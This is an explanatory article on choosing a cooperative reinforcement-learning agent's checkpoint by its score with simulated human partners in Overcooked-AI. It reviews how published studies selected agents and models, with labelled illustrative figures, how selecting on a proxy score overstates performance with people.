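# Choosing a cooperative agent's checkpoint by its score with simulated humans

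## Cooperative agents, simulated humans and the choice of a checkpoint

Human-AI coordination is a branch of machine learning concerned with agents that work with people on a shared task. Researchers usually train such an agent, the cooperator, by reinforcement learning. A neural network performs the task in simulation, often for millions of steps, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters towards behaviour that earned more reward. The software periodically saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, and each checkpoint is a complete agent that a person could play with. Because training involves chance, researchers also repeat a run from several seeds (the random values from which a run starts), and runs that differ only in seed can produce agents that behave differently.

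A single training run can produce too many checkpoints to test with people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) saved a checkpoint every ten million steps of runs a billion steps long, which makes 100 checkpoints per run. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) recruited 73 people and paid each of them $11 for about half an hour, and each person tried six agents. The 66 participants in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) each played with three agents. Testing every checkpoint from one 100-checkpoint run in 100 one-minute games with people, on one map, would take about 167 hours of play. The whole human study by Strouse and colleagues, in which 114 participants played 20 one-minute games each, took 38 hours of play.

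Researchers score their agents with a human proxy, a simulated partner that stands in for a person, and then test at most a few of the agents with people. Strouse and colleagues use artificial partners as "a cheap proxy of performance with humans" and let the scores guide which agents enter the human study. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares kinds of test partner, rating human players as costly and not reproducible, and human proxies as reproducible at medium cost. It also marks the proxies down for lack of variety and for a poor match with the partners an agent will meet in real use.

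### Overcooked-AI

Most of the evidence comes from one game, Overcooked-AI, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) as a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small grid kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving hatch. Each delivery earns both players the same reward of 20, so a score of 160 means eight soups. At every step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them. An episode in the 2019 study lasted 400 steps.

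The five original layouts pose different problems. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks often bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a separate area, one better placed for onions and the other for deliveries. Coordination Ring is a loop, which works if both cooks move in the same direction. Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, pairs do better if they think of passing onions over the counter instead of carrying them around it.

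Researchers use the game mainly to study zero-shot coordination, which is cooperation with a partner the agent has not trained or practised with. Zhang and colleagues report over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked.

Self-play, in which an agent trains with a copy of itself, has worked very well in competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues argue that this success doesn't carry over to cooperative games because the payoffs differ. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent's mistake can only raise the agent's score. When the players share one payoff, a partner's mistake lowers the score for both, and the loss is greatest where the agent's plan relied on the partner's best move. In their toy example, the agent heads for a branch worth 8, but its partner makes a mistake and the pair score 1.

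Coordination can fail even when the partner makes no mistake, because two copies of one agent can settle on any habit that works for them, and a new partner has no way of knowing it. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they tended to expect movement in only one direction during a given part of the task, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. A high self-play score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will play well with people, and a checkpoint chosen for that score may simply be the one most settled in habits that only its copies share.

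The 2019 agents each trained on a single kitchen, and Carroll and colleagues suspected that self-play might work better with practice on many layouts. According to Zhang and colleagues, Jha and colleagues found in 2025 that self-play across a wide range of generated kitchens can produce agents that work well with people. But this training doesn't remove private habits altogether. When Zhang and colleagues changed both the map and the artificial partner in a simpler foraging game, agents trained this way earned about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

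### How Carroll and colleagues built their simulated human

The proxy in Carroll and colleagues' study comes from behaviour cloning (BC), which treats imitation as a classification problem. Given the state of the game, a BC model predicts how likely the recorded person was to take each of the six actions. Training penalises the model for giving a low probability to the action the person took, and does not teach it to score points.

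The data came from pairs of people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each game ran for about 1,200 steps. The researchers discarded incomplete games and those that scored below roughly what one person could manage alone. This left between 12 and 17 games per layout, about 16 on most. A proxy built from these games therefore imitates only players who were at least passable together.

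Next they randomly divided the games for each layout into two groups and split every game into two single-player records, one for each cook. They trained a model called BC on one group and a model called H_proxy on the other. Both were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. Their input was 64 hand-picked features, such as the relative positions of the other player and the nearest onion, because there were too few games to train a network on the raw state. The cooperator then trained with BC as its partner and did not play with H_proxy until the test.

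The researchers also selected the simulated human. For each layout, they trained five BC models and five H_proxy models from different seeds and picked one of each by hand. They reasoned that an imitator usually does slightly worse than the person it imitates, so they looked for an H_proxy, the stand-in for the real person, that scored slightly higher than its BC counterpart. That heuristic is sensible, but it means "the human" in later tests is one selected network out of five.

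The models also sometimes got stuck repeating one action forever, such as walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues patched this with a hard-coded rule that makes a model take a random action after it has stayed in the same position for three or more consecutive timesteps. As far as they could tell, the rule had no unintended effects. But when a cooperator blocks the proxy's path, the proxy soon starts moving at random, and a real person may respond differently.

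*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) also reports BC agents in Overcooked that spend most of their time on one spot, and hypothesizes that the recorded game ran too fast for people to react. Some of this stillness may be faithful imitation, though, since Strouse and colleagues found that the people in their own study rarely moved.

When paired with themselves, most of the 2019 models scored about as well as an average human on Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but markedly worse on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. They also do not adapt during a game, whereas people learn an agent's quirks within an episode and work around them.

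Later papers still use the same method and files. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) reuses the published data and BC models for the original layouts, and *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) tests with the model included in the Overcooked-AI code, separately from its tests with real people. Zhang and colleagues trained new models on the 2019 games, using 70% of the games for one model and 30% for another that they use only for evaluation, so the evaluation model was trained on just three to five games per layout. Outside Overcooked, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides four human proxies for the cooperative card game Hanabi.

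### The selection rule

Suppose a run has left K checkpoints, c_1 to c_K. For a checkpoint c and a partner p, the expected return is

J(c, p) = E[ R_1 + R_2 + … + R_T ]

where R_t is the shared reward at step t, T is the length of the episode, and E stands for the average over everything random in the game, including the action choices of both players. Nobody can compute J exactly in a game like this, so the researcher lets each checkpoint play n episodes with the proxy and takes the mean:

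Ĵ(c_i, proxy) = (G_1 + G_2 + … + G_n) / n

Here G_1 is the total reward from the first episode that c_i plays with the proxy, G_2 from the second, and so on. The selection rule keeps only the checkpoint with the largest Ĵ(c_i, proxy). Carroll and colleagues used 100 episodes per agent for their simulated results, which is easy when both players are programs.

What the researcher wants to maximise is a different quantity:

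J(c_i, people) = the average of J(c_i, p) over partners p drawn from a population of people

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines the target in much this way. It represents each person's style, skill and reaction speed with a hidden variable, and defines the best cooperator as the one with the highest expected return over the distribution of that variable in the human population.

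The average is taken over a population, which researchers can seldom choose freely. Liang and colleagues recruited on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and concede that its users may not represent people in general. Players' preferences also vary within any population. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes, in a version of the game that has both. A cooperator that ignores this preference puts an onion in the pot and ruins the soup. How much such players lower J(c_i, people) depends on how common they are, and a proxy cloned from a dozen or so onion-only games contains no information about that.

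Running more episodes brings Ĵ(c_i, proxy) closer to J(c_i, proxy), but does not reduce the gap between J(c_i, proxy) and J(c_i, people). If that gap is the same for every checkpoint, the order of the checkpoints and the choice stay the same. A gap that varies between checkpoints can change both. Taking the maximum adds a separate error, and *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a robotics benchmark, notes that the best score among about 20 checkpoints is biased upwards.

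### Four choices that can use the same proxy

"Selecting on the proxy" can refer to any of four decisions, which differ in what the candidates have in common.

| Choice | The candidates | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Copies from different moments of one run | Seed, hyperparameters, method |
| Seed | Runs from different random starting values | Hyperparameters, method |
| Hyperparameters | Runs under different settings, such as the learning rate | Method |
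| Training method | For example, self-play and training with a BC partner | The game and the proxy |

The same rule can also choose between seeds or settings, with c_1 to c_K standing for those instead of moments in a run. It needn't pick the highest score. Strouse and colleagues trained their cooperator with pools of artificial partners in six sizes, from 4 to 128, and compared the results by the number of soups delivered with their own H_proxy. Deliveries rose from 8.4 with 4 partners to 10.6 with 32, then levelled off (10.4 with 64, 10.8 with 128). The researchers chose 32, where the plateau began, although 128 scored highest.

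Selecting across seeds and hyperparameters as well as checkpoints multiplies the number of candidates. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, searched for hyperparameters, trained five seeds, and used the best checkpoint across them in their experiments with people. A hypothetical project with 100 checkpoints per run, five seeds and six hyperparameter settings has 3,000 agents to choose from before anyone compares training methods. If the project scores them all with one proxy, it selects the agent with the highest of 3,000 scores on that particular proxy.

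Comparisons between methods tend to be less affected by luck, because researchers commonly average over seeds. Carroll and colleagues report means over five seeds, so one lucky run is not enough to make a method look good. Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing a seed by drawing one of eight at random for each game with a person. Averaging does not help if the proxy is biased toward one method across all its seeds.

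### Training partners, selection partners and reporting partners

A project can use a proxy in three ways. A training partner plays with the cooperator while the learning algorithm is still updating the cooperator's parameters. A selection partner plays with the finished candidates, and the researcher uses the scores from those games to choose which candidate to keep. A reporting partner plays with the chosen agent, and the paper reports the scores they get together.

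Saved checkpoints can also serve as training partners, a use that is easily confused with checkpoint selection. In fictitious co-play, a method from Strouse and colleagues, 32 agents first learn separately by self-play. The researchers keep three checkpoints of each: the untrained agent, the fully trained one, and the one whose reward came closest to half the final level. These 96 frozen agents then serve as partners for a new cooperator. The half-trained copies are included because they play badly, which gets the cooperator used to partners of every skill level. Leaving out the earlier checkpoints cut the cooperator's deliveries with H_proxy from 10.6 to 4.7. The researchers choose the 96 without using a human proxy, and the question of selection arises only afterwards, when the new cooperator has its own checkpoints.

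Carroll and colleagues kept BC for training and H_proxy for reporting, and other groups also used separate partners for the two. In *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, for instance, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) trained with a varied population of artificial agents and tested with H_proxy before testing with real people. In one case, Carroll and colleagues deliberately used H_proxy for both training and scoring, to see how well a "gold standard" agent could do if it knew its partner perfectly. The gap between that agent's score and the score of the agent trained with BC shows how much an imperfect model of the partner lowers the score when the partner is H_proxy.

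Keeping the two human models separate offers limited protection. BC and H_proxy come from different games, but they share the recruitment, the features, the network design and the rule for getting unstuck. Carroll and colleagues think BC is in all likelihood closer to H_proxy than to a real human. Liang and colleagues warn that agents trained with a human proxy can easily exploit the test score, even when the test proxy comes from held-out data. They leave such agents out of the automatic evaluation and judge them only by games with people.

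Checkpoint selection is a separate source of leakage, because a proxy that the cooperator never trained with can still determine which checkpoint is kept. Other fields handle this by splitting the data further. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), for example, compares checkpoints on a development set, fixes the choice, and only then runs the final test set. In Overcooked, the held-out half of the human games often has to serve for both selection and testing. If a paper uses H_proxy to pick a checkpoint and then reports that checkpoint's score with H_proxy, those games have served as a development set, and an independent test requires a different partner.

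## What published studies say about how they chose their agents

Researchers usually describe at length how they trained an agent, but say much less about how they picked the finished one. Five teams working on Overcooked between 2019 and 2026 scored agents with a behaviour-cloned proxy and also tested agents with people. None of the five states a rule for keeping the best-scoring checkpoint from a cooperator's training run. McDonald and Gonzalez, who are not among the five teams, do state that they used the best checkpoint across five seeds. The five teams made many other choices, including the size of a partner pool, the hyperparameters, the variant of a method and the simulated human itself, and they document some of these well.

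The three recent teams use related methods. Liang and colleagues' method, GAMMA, trains a generative model on recorded games played by people or artificial agents, and samples new training partners from it. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds an adversary, a second learner that searches the generative model for partners with whom the cooperator does badly. Zhang and colleagues train a pool of partners across many generated kitchens, then train a cooperator with that pool.

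| Study | What the researchers selected | Selection partner | Reporting partner | Which agent people met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Hyperparameters and training schedule | Not stated | H_proxy; people | Seed and checkpoint not stated; trained before the final retuning |
| Strouse and colleagues | Agents for the human study | H_proxy, 60 self-play agents, five untrained agents | The same three groups; people | Seed and checkpoint not stated |
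| Strouse and colleagues | Number of training partners | H_proxy | H_proxy and the other two groups; people | Agent trained with the chosen pool of 32 |
| Liang and colleagues | Hyperparameters | Not stated | BC proxy; held-out self-play agents; people | One of five seeds, drawn at random; checkpoint not stated |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Hyperparameters | Not stated | BC proxy; people | Randomly sampled checkpoint from one of five seeds |
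| Zhang and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Cross-play partners; BC proxy; people | One of eight seeds, drawn at random; checkpoint not stated |

"Not stated" means only that the paper doesn't report how the checkpoint was chosen. The researchers may have used the last checkpoint of each run. That is a natural reading where they trained for a fixed number of steps, as Strouse and colleagues did for a billion steps, Liang and colleagues for 100 or 150 million, and Zhang and colleagues for three billion. But they could also have saved checkpoints during training and gone back for the best one.

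The difference between the best checkpoint and the last one is small if the score rises and then stays flat, but it can be large if the score peaks early. Liang and colleagues tried a cooperator that also received an estimate of its partner's style as input, and found that it learned faster but got worse with longer training. They left it out of the main experiments because its performance was unstable. The best and last checkpoints of an agent like that would give quite different results.

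When a paper doesn't explain how a checkpoint was chosen, the code can show it. These projects share some of their code. Liang and colleagues built on the code from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*. Chaudhary and colleagues adapted that code and GAMMA's, and Zhang and colleagues reused Liang and colleagues' data processing and behaviour cloning. A default for which checkpoint to save or load could therefore pass from one project to the next without anyone mentioning it in a paper.

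### Fictitious co-play

Strouse and colleagues are the most open about using artificial partners to select agents. They used scores with held-out partners to guide their model selection, which allowed them to be "more targeted" about the agents they included in the human study.

The study used three groups of held-out partners. The first was its own H_proxy. The second was 60 self-play agents, covering five seeds, four network designs and three stages of training. The third was the five untrained agents from those 60 that could most simply represent a partner with almost no skill.

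Each cooperator played ten games of 540 steps with every partner on every layout. With five seeds per training method and five layouts, each method's score with the single H_proxy is based on 250 games, and its score with the 60 self-play agents on 15,000. H_proxy was the only one of these partners that came from human data, so the evidence closest to people came from a single partner and far fewer games. More games would have made that score more precise, but it would still have covered only one simulated person.

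Strouse and colleagues do not say whether they used the scores to choose between training methods, seeds or checkpoints. They also do not say how they weighed the three groups, which matters if one cooperator does better with H_proxy and another with the self-play agents.

They compared four versions of fictitious co-play, which differed in whether the partners included earlier checkpoints and whether the partners had varied network designs. The standard version delivered 10.6 soups with H_proxy, 11.2 with the 60 self-play agents and 8.6 with the untrained agents. Adding varied network designs brought no benefit, with scores of 9.9, 11.1 and 8.4. The human results do not include this version, which is consistent with a selection between versions of the method.

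The scores were not a simple cut-off, though. The version without earlier checkpoints came last of the four with every group, at 4.7, 6.9 and 1.0 soups, but it was still tested with people, as a comparison to see whether earlier checkpoints also mattered with human partners. A version that used varied network designs instead of earlier checkpoints did better with all three groups, but it does not appear in the human results. The choice was therefore probably guided by the scores rather than made by picking the highest.

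The choice of population size is easier to follow because Strouse and colleagues name the partner and publish the scores. They settled on 32 for all their experiments, the size at which deliveries with H_proxy levelled off. The score of 10.6 that supported this choice is also the one they report when they compare fictitious co-play with its variants, so they used H_proxy both to choose the population size and to report the result.

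I would not expect this to have inflated the result much, and neither should a reader of the paper who looks at the spread.

The standard deviation across seeds was 0.5 soups at 32 partners and 0.6 at 128, so the scores from 32 upwards are hard to tell apart. Strouse and colleagues did not choose the size with the highest score. Going from 16 partners to 32 gained 0.4 soups, while the gap to the version without earlier checkpoints was 5.9. That gap also appears with the two groups of partners that had no stated role in choosing the size, although the cooperator had trained with other agents much like them.

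Strouse and colleagues also used 32 agents for their population-play baseline, in which agents train together in random pairings. They publish scores by population size only for fictitious co-play, so it is unclear whether 32 suits population play equally well. To score the baseline, they trained one population and took its first five agents, regardless of performance. Those five had trained with each other, while the five fictitious co-play agents came from separate runs, so the spread among five agents means something different for each method.

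Later studies used smaller populations. In the GAMMA study, Liang and colleagues built their fictitious co-play (FCP) baseline from eight self-play agents with three checkpoints each, and Zhang and colleagues list populations of eight for each population-based method. Equal populations make comparisons between methods fairer, but the FCP agent that people played with in the GAMMA study had a quarter as many independently trained partners as the version Strouse and colleagues chose.

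### How researchers chose the simulated humans

A proxy is also a trained network, so researchers must select one before they can use it to select agents. In preliminary experiments, Carroll and colleagues compared behaviour cloning (BC) with generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains an imitator to fool a second network that tries to distinguish its play from the recorded play. The cloned models performed better, so they used cloning throughout. They then picked one BC model and one H_proxy by hand from the five of each.

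Five models of each kind allow 25 pairings per layout, but the simulated results use only one of them. The error bars in those results show the variation between five seeds of the cooperator. Every cooperator on a layout met the same H_proxy, so a narrow error bar is not evidence that the result would hold with a different simulated human.

Strouse and colleagues based the training length of their simulated humans on where each model's reward peaked when it played with a copy of itself. They trained the BC partner for 32,000 gradient steps and H_proxy for 61,000. They compare this to early stopping, the common practice of ending training when performance on held-out data stops improving. The method effectively selects the best checkpoint of each simulated human, but they describe no such rule for the cooperator.

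Behaviour cloning trains a model to predict human actions, but both teams used the score to decide which model to keep. This is defensible because small errors accumulate over a game, and a clone that predicts single actions well can still get stuck in a corner. A respectable score is therefore some evidence that the model plays like a competent person over a whole episode. Strouse and colleagues even found that they could do without the random-action rule that Carroll and colleagues had needed to free stuck clones.

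The score is also a poor measure of how closely a model resembles people in other respects. A model can score higher by hesitating less than people do, or by settling into a routine that works well with a copy of itself. A model that faithfully imitates slow or erratic players would score lower, so choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint would tend to discard it. Neither paper contains a test of how much this happened. Carroll and colleagues set aside 15% of each half of the data for validation, which would allow a choice by predictive accuracy, but they describe the final choice in terms of reward.

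Zhang and colleagues trained each clone for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, and mention no choice among seeds. This left less room to select a convenient simulated human, but the one they used could have come from an unlucky training run.

### Retuning after the user study

Carroll and colleagues report simulated and human results under the same agent names, but the results come from different agents. After obtaining both sets of results, they improved the hyperparameters, trained new agents and updated the simulated results. They did not rerun the user study. They disclose this in an appendix and describe the differences in hyperparameters as slight.

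The paper does not state which scores guided the retuning. They could have been scores with H_proxy, scores with BC, or the agents' own training reward. If they were scores with H_proxy, the simulated results were measured with the same partner used to choose the settings.

Carroll and colleagues had many settings to tune. They trained a separate agent for each layout and list separate settings for each, including learning rates and the length of an initial period of self-play. They added this period because agents that trained with a competent human model from the start often relied on the model and never learned to play well themselves. On four layouts, the agent began in self-play and moved gradually to the BC partner. On Forced Coordination, where neither player can earn anything alone, it trained with BC from the beginning. Liang and colleagues used one set of hyperparameters for the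 cooperator on all layouts, which left fewer chances to choose a setting that scored well by luck.

One baseline in the 2019 study, population-based training, selects agents during training. Three agents play with each other, and at intervals the algorithm replaces the worst with a copy of the best that has slightly altered hyperparameters. It judges each agent by its play with the others, without a human model, so the selection cannot favour quirks of H_proxy.

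The retuning complicates one of the paper's main comparisons. Training with a human model helped less with people than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that people adapt to awkward agents in a way that H_proxy can't. This is plausible, but retuning could produce the same pattern. Suppose the original BC-trained agent beat the self-play agent by 40 points both with H_proxy and with people, and retuning then widened the simulated lead to 60. The published figures would show a weaker effect with people, even though H_proxy had predicted the original effect exactly. Retuning could equally have narrowed the simulated lead and hidden part of a real difference between simulation and people. Simulated scores for the agents that people played with would separate the two explanations, but Carroll and colleagues do not compare them with the new scores.

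### Which agent people met

In the two older studies, Carroll et al. and Strouse et al. each trained five seeds per method and averaged over them in simulation. For the games with people, they describe the training method but do not say which seed the participants played with. They may have used all five, one chosen for its score, or one chosen arbitrarily.

Carroll and colleagues show standard errors across participants, and Strouse and colleagues' statistical model allows for differences between participants but has no term for differences between seeds. If a study used only one seed per method, its analysis shows that people did better with one particular agent than with another, but not how much of that difference would remain after a new training run.

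The three recent teams chose their agents at random. Liang and colleagues trained five seeds of each method and randomly selected one for each round of play. Zhang and colleagues chose from eight seeds, and say they did so randomly to control for variation between seeds. Chaudhary and colleagues write that they loaded "a randomly sampled checkpoint chosen from 1 of 5 random seeds".

That last phrase could mean a random point in a random training run, in which case some participants may have been paired with agents from early in training. More likely, "checkpoint" just means a saved model, and the agents were the finished ones from the five seeds. On either reading, nobody picked the agent by its score with the proxy.

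Drawing seeds at random keeps one lucky seed from representing a whole method, and the average over many games estimates how well the method does with people. But that average gives little information about any one agent. Chaudhary and colleagues had 40 participants each play one round with each of six methods, so each method's five seeds shared about 40 games, or about eight per seed. In Zhang and colleagues' study, each method had 73 games, or about nine per seed, split between two layouts. With so few games per seed, it would be hard to tell whether the agent with the best proxy score was also the best with people.

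Random assignment also cannot undo earlier choices, because all five seeds share the same hyperparameters, network design and training method. If the researchers had tuned these on a proxy, the tuning would affect every seed. Liang and colleagues and Chaudhary and colleagues both mention preliminary experiments to find the best hyperparameters and training frameworks, but neither team states which partner it used to judge them.

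### Choosing with people

Liang and colleagues seem to have used people as selection partners too, in the GAMMA study. One version of their method starts from a generative model of artificial partners and adjusts it with a small amount of human data. The model has an encoder, which compresses a recorded game into a short code for the player's style, and a decoder, which turns such a code back into actions. They first compared adjusting only the decoder with adjusting both parts, and had people play with the resulting cooperators.

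Adjusting both parts scored 92 on Counter Circuit, against 83 for adjusting the decoder alone. On Multi-strategy Counter, a layout that Liang and colleagues designed so that players can make onion or tomato soup, adjusting both parts scored only 34, against 104 for adjusting the decoder alone. They suspected that adjusting the whole model had overfitted the few human games available. They then found that a stronger penalty for straying from a simple distribution of codes largely closed this gap. They keep the early human scores in an appendix, labeled "outdated".

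The version in the final human results also differs in its starting population, which was trained with Zhao and colleagues' maximum-entropy method. The early version started from a fictitious co-play population, and Liang and colleagues do not explain the switch. Their main text describes adjusting both the encoder and the decoder, but parts of the appendix label the agent as the decoder-only variant, so it is not entirely clear which variant the final participants were paired with.

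Choosing a variant by its results with people avoids fitting it to a proxy, but can still fit it to the circumstances of the test, such as the two layouts, the length of the games and the kind of person who signs up. Liang and colleagues do not say whether anyone took part in both rounds.

Such choices can carry over into later papers. Chaudhary and colleagues built their generative model from a maximum-entropy population because Liang and colleagues had got their best results with one. They then tested their new method on the same two layouts, again with participants from Prolific, so the earlier human results became selection data for the later study. Using new participants protects the later study against fitting to particular individuals, but a population that happened to suit those two layouts would have kept its advantage.

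## Why the best score with a proxy overstates performance with people

A checkpoint can get the highest score with a human proxy because it plays well with people, because it suits that proxy, or because it got lucky in the test games. The researcher sees only the combined score, and picking the highest one favours all three. The winner's score therefore usually overstates how well it plays with people, even if nobody trained on the proxy or did anything improper. *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) describes the general problem, which is that an estimate can be unbiased for every model before selection and still be too optimistic for the selected model.

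### A simple model of the selected score

For checkpoint c_i, write

p_i = a + h_i + b_i + e_i

Here p_i is the measured proxy score, Ĵ(c_i, proxy), and h_i is the expected score with people, J(c_i, people). The constant a is any offset shared by all checkpoints. For example, a slow proxy might reduce every agent's score by one soup. This offset doesn't affect the ranking, so it is left out below. The proxy-specific gain, b_i, is the part of the expected proxy score that doesn't carry over to people, and e_i is sampling noise from the particular episodes played.

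Suppose that h, b and e each follow a normal distribution across checkpoints, and that the K checkpoints are independent. Let m_K be the expected value of the largest of K independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. m_K is about 1.54 for 10 checkpoints, 2.25 for 50, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so each further checkpoint adds less than the one before. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) uses the same quantity to analyze how much better the best of K models looks than it is.

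Compared with an average checkpoint, the winner's proxy score is higher by

gain with the proxy = m_K × sd(p)

where sd(p) is the standard deviation of the proxy scores across checkpoints. To find how much of this reaches people, we need the average h among checkpoints with a given proxy score. For normal variables this is a straight line in p, with slope cov(h, p) / var(p). The covariance, cov(h, p), measures how far the two scores rise and fall together, and var(p) is the square of sd(p). The selection rule looks at nothing except p, so the winner's expected h lies on that line too. Multiplying the slope by the proxy gain gives

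gain with people = m_K × cov(h, p) / sd(p)

The difference between the two gains is the selection optimism. If h, b and e are independent, then cov(h, p) is var(h), and var(p) is the sum of the three variances.

### Choosing from 50 checkpoints

The scores in this and later examples are invented for illustration. They are in Overcooked points, and each soup is worth 20 points.

If 50 checkpoints have independent h, b and e with standard deviations of 10, 10 and 5, the variances add up to 100 + 100 + 25 = 225, so sd(p) is 15. The winner's proxy score is 2.25 × 15, or about 34 points, above the average checkpoint. Its expected score with people is 2.25 × 100 / 15 = 15 points above average. Selection optimism is therefore about 19 points, or nearly one soup per game.

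The 34 points divide in proportion to the variances, with 15 from h, 15 from b and about 4 from e. It would therefore be a mistake to report all 34 as the expected gain with people. Selection was still worth doing, because the winner is expected to score 15 points more with people than a checkpoint picked at random. A researcher who knew every h exactly would have gained 22.5 points.

If all 50 checkpoints were equally good with people and with the proxy, their scores would differ only because of e. The highest score would still be about 11 points (2.25 × 5) above the average.

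### More episodes remove the luck but not the fit

Sampling noise shrinks with more test episodes. If single episodes varied with a standard deviation of 50 points, the mean of 100 episodes would have 5 points of noise, as in the example, and the mean of 400 would have 2.5. De la Pena and colleagues prove that, for models scored on the same data, the bias per observation goes to zero as observations accumulate, provided that one model is truly the best.

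But "best" in that proof means best on the distribution that supplies the observations, which here is play with the proxy. In the example, going from 100 to 400 episodes raises the expected gain with people from 15 points to 15.7, and unlimited episodes would raise it only to about 16. The gain with the proxy would then be about 32, so half of it would still be specific to the proxy, even though the researcher would have measured the proxy score extremely precisely.

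Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed that sampling noise alone can mislead model selection. They tuned a classifier's hyperparameters by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and scores on the rest. In one experiment, they generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each from a known distribution, so they could compute the true error as well as the estimate. The estimated error kept falling throughout tuning. On average, the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the later steps fitted the hyperparameters to chance patterns in the 64 examples.

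They also compared a simple and a flexible version of the classifier on 13 benchmark datasets. The simple version has one scale setting for all input features, and the flexible one has a separate setting for each. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one, so with perfect tuning it would never do worse. In practice, it had a significantly lower test error on just one dataset. On the "heart" dataset, the flexible version scored better than the simple one on the tuning criterion (37.0 versus 42.6, where lower is better) but had a higher test error (22.8% versus 16.7%).

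The simple model of h, b and e cannot produce that reversal because it draws all candidates from the same distribution. A wider search can add candidates that are worse on average but whose scores vary so much that one of them gets the highest score. For cooperative agents, these could be unstable checkpoints from early in training or from extreme hyperparameter settings.

Cawley and Talbot argue that low variance matters at least as much as lack of bias in a criterion for choosing a model. An error that is the same for every candidate doesn't change which one scores best, but random error can, even if it averages to zero. Their validation and test examples came from the same source, though, so larger validation sets could solve most of their problem. When they increased the validation set from 64 examples to 256, the chosen settings clustered more tightly around the best ones.

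With a human proxy, part of b also comes from the small sample of recorded games used to train the clone. If those players happened to favour one side of the kitchen, the clone will too, and a checkpoint that keeps to the other side will score well with it in every test. Recording more people would reduce this part of b, but playing more episodes with the finished proxy would not.

### Testing the winner with a second proxy

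One check is to test the chosen checkpoint with a proxy that wasn't used to select it. How much this reveals depends on what the two proxies have in common.

Suppose 80 of the 100 units of variance in b come from features that both proxies share, and 20 from features of the selection proxy alone. The second proxy also has features of its own, but the selection did not favour agents that suit them, so on average they add nothing to the winner's score. The shared features add 2.25 × 80 / 15 = 12 points. The winner's measured gain with the second proxy is therefore 15 + 12 = 27 points, while its true gain is 15.

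| Illustrative test of the chosen checkpoint | Gain over an average checkpoint | Sources of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Score used for selection | about 34 | h, all of b, and luck |
| New episodes with the same proxy | 30 | h and all of b |
| Second proxy | 27 | h and the shared part of b |
| People | 15 | h |

The second proxy's score of 27 still overstates performance with people by 12 points, compared with 19 points for the selection proxy's score of 34. Testing with the second proxy removed the part of the overestimate that came from luck and from quirks specific to the selection proxy, but it could not reveal errors that the two proxies share. A researcher could mistake the drop from 34 to 27 for the usual small loss on held-out data and take it as confirmation that the agent generalises.

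BC and H_proxy could easily share that much, since Carroll and colleagues built them in the same way, but the figure of 80 is invented. Researchers can't calculate the real figure from proxy scores alone, because an advantage that appears with both proxies could come from a quirk they share or could carry over to people. Tests with other kinds of artificial partner can give some indication, but only games with people distinguish these cases directly.

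### When selection makes the agent worse for people

With independent h and b, selection always helps people a little. It can harm them if the checkpoints that gain most from the proxy's quirks also tend to be worse with people. Keep sd(h) at 10 and sd(e) at 5, raise sd(b) to 15, and let b and h have a correlation of −0.8. Their covariance is then −0.8 × 10 × 15 = −120. This gives

var(p) = 100 + 225 + 25 − 2 × 120 = 110

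so sd(p) is about 10.5. The covariance of h with p is 100 − 120 = −20. With 50 checkpoints, the winner gains about 24 points with the proxy and loses about 4 with people. Picking a checkpoint at random would have been better, and the proxy scores show no sign of trouble.

The loss occurs only under fairly extreme conditions, when the correlation between h and b is below −sd(h)/sd(b), which is about −0.67 here. If b varies less than h, the loss cannot occur, because the correlation would have to be below −1.

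A negative correlation between b and h can be harmless. Suppose a proxy is so passive that score differences between checkpoints are half as large as they are with people. Then b equals −h/2, a perfect negative correlation, but the proxy still ranks the checkpoints correctly.

A harmful correlation could arise in Overcooked if an agent learned to stand in a corridor and rely on its partner to move out of the way. The clone's rule for getting unstuck may soon move it aside, while a person may stand and wait. The more an agent relies on this habit, the better it might do with the clone and the worse with the person. This example is hypothetical, and experiments would be needed to show how often real checkpoints behave this way.

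### Goodhart's law

These effects are instances of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure ceases to be a good one once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four mechanisms. Two of them, regressional and extremal, can arise from selection alone. The other two, causal and adversarial, involve someone intervening in the system or an agent with goals of its own. Choosing between finished checkpoints doesn't change how any of them plays, so only the first two mechanisms are relevant here.

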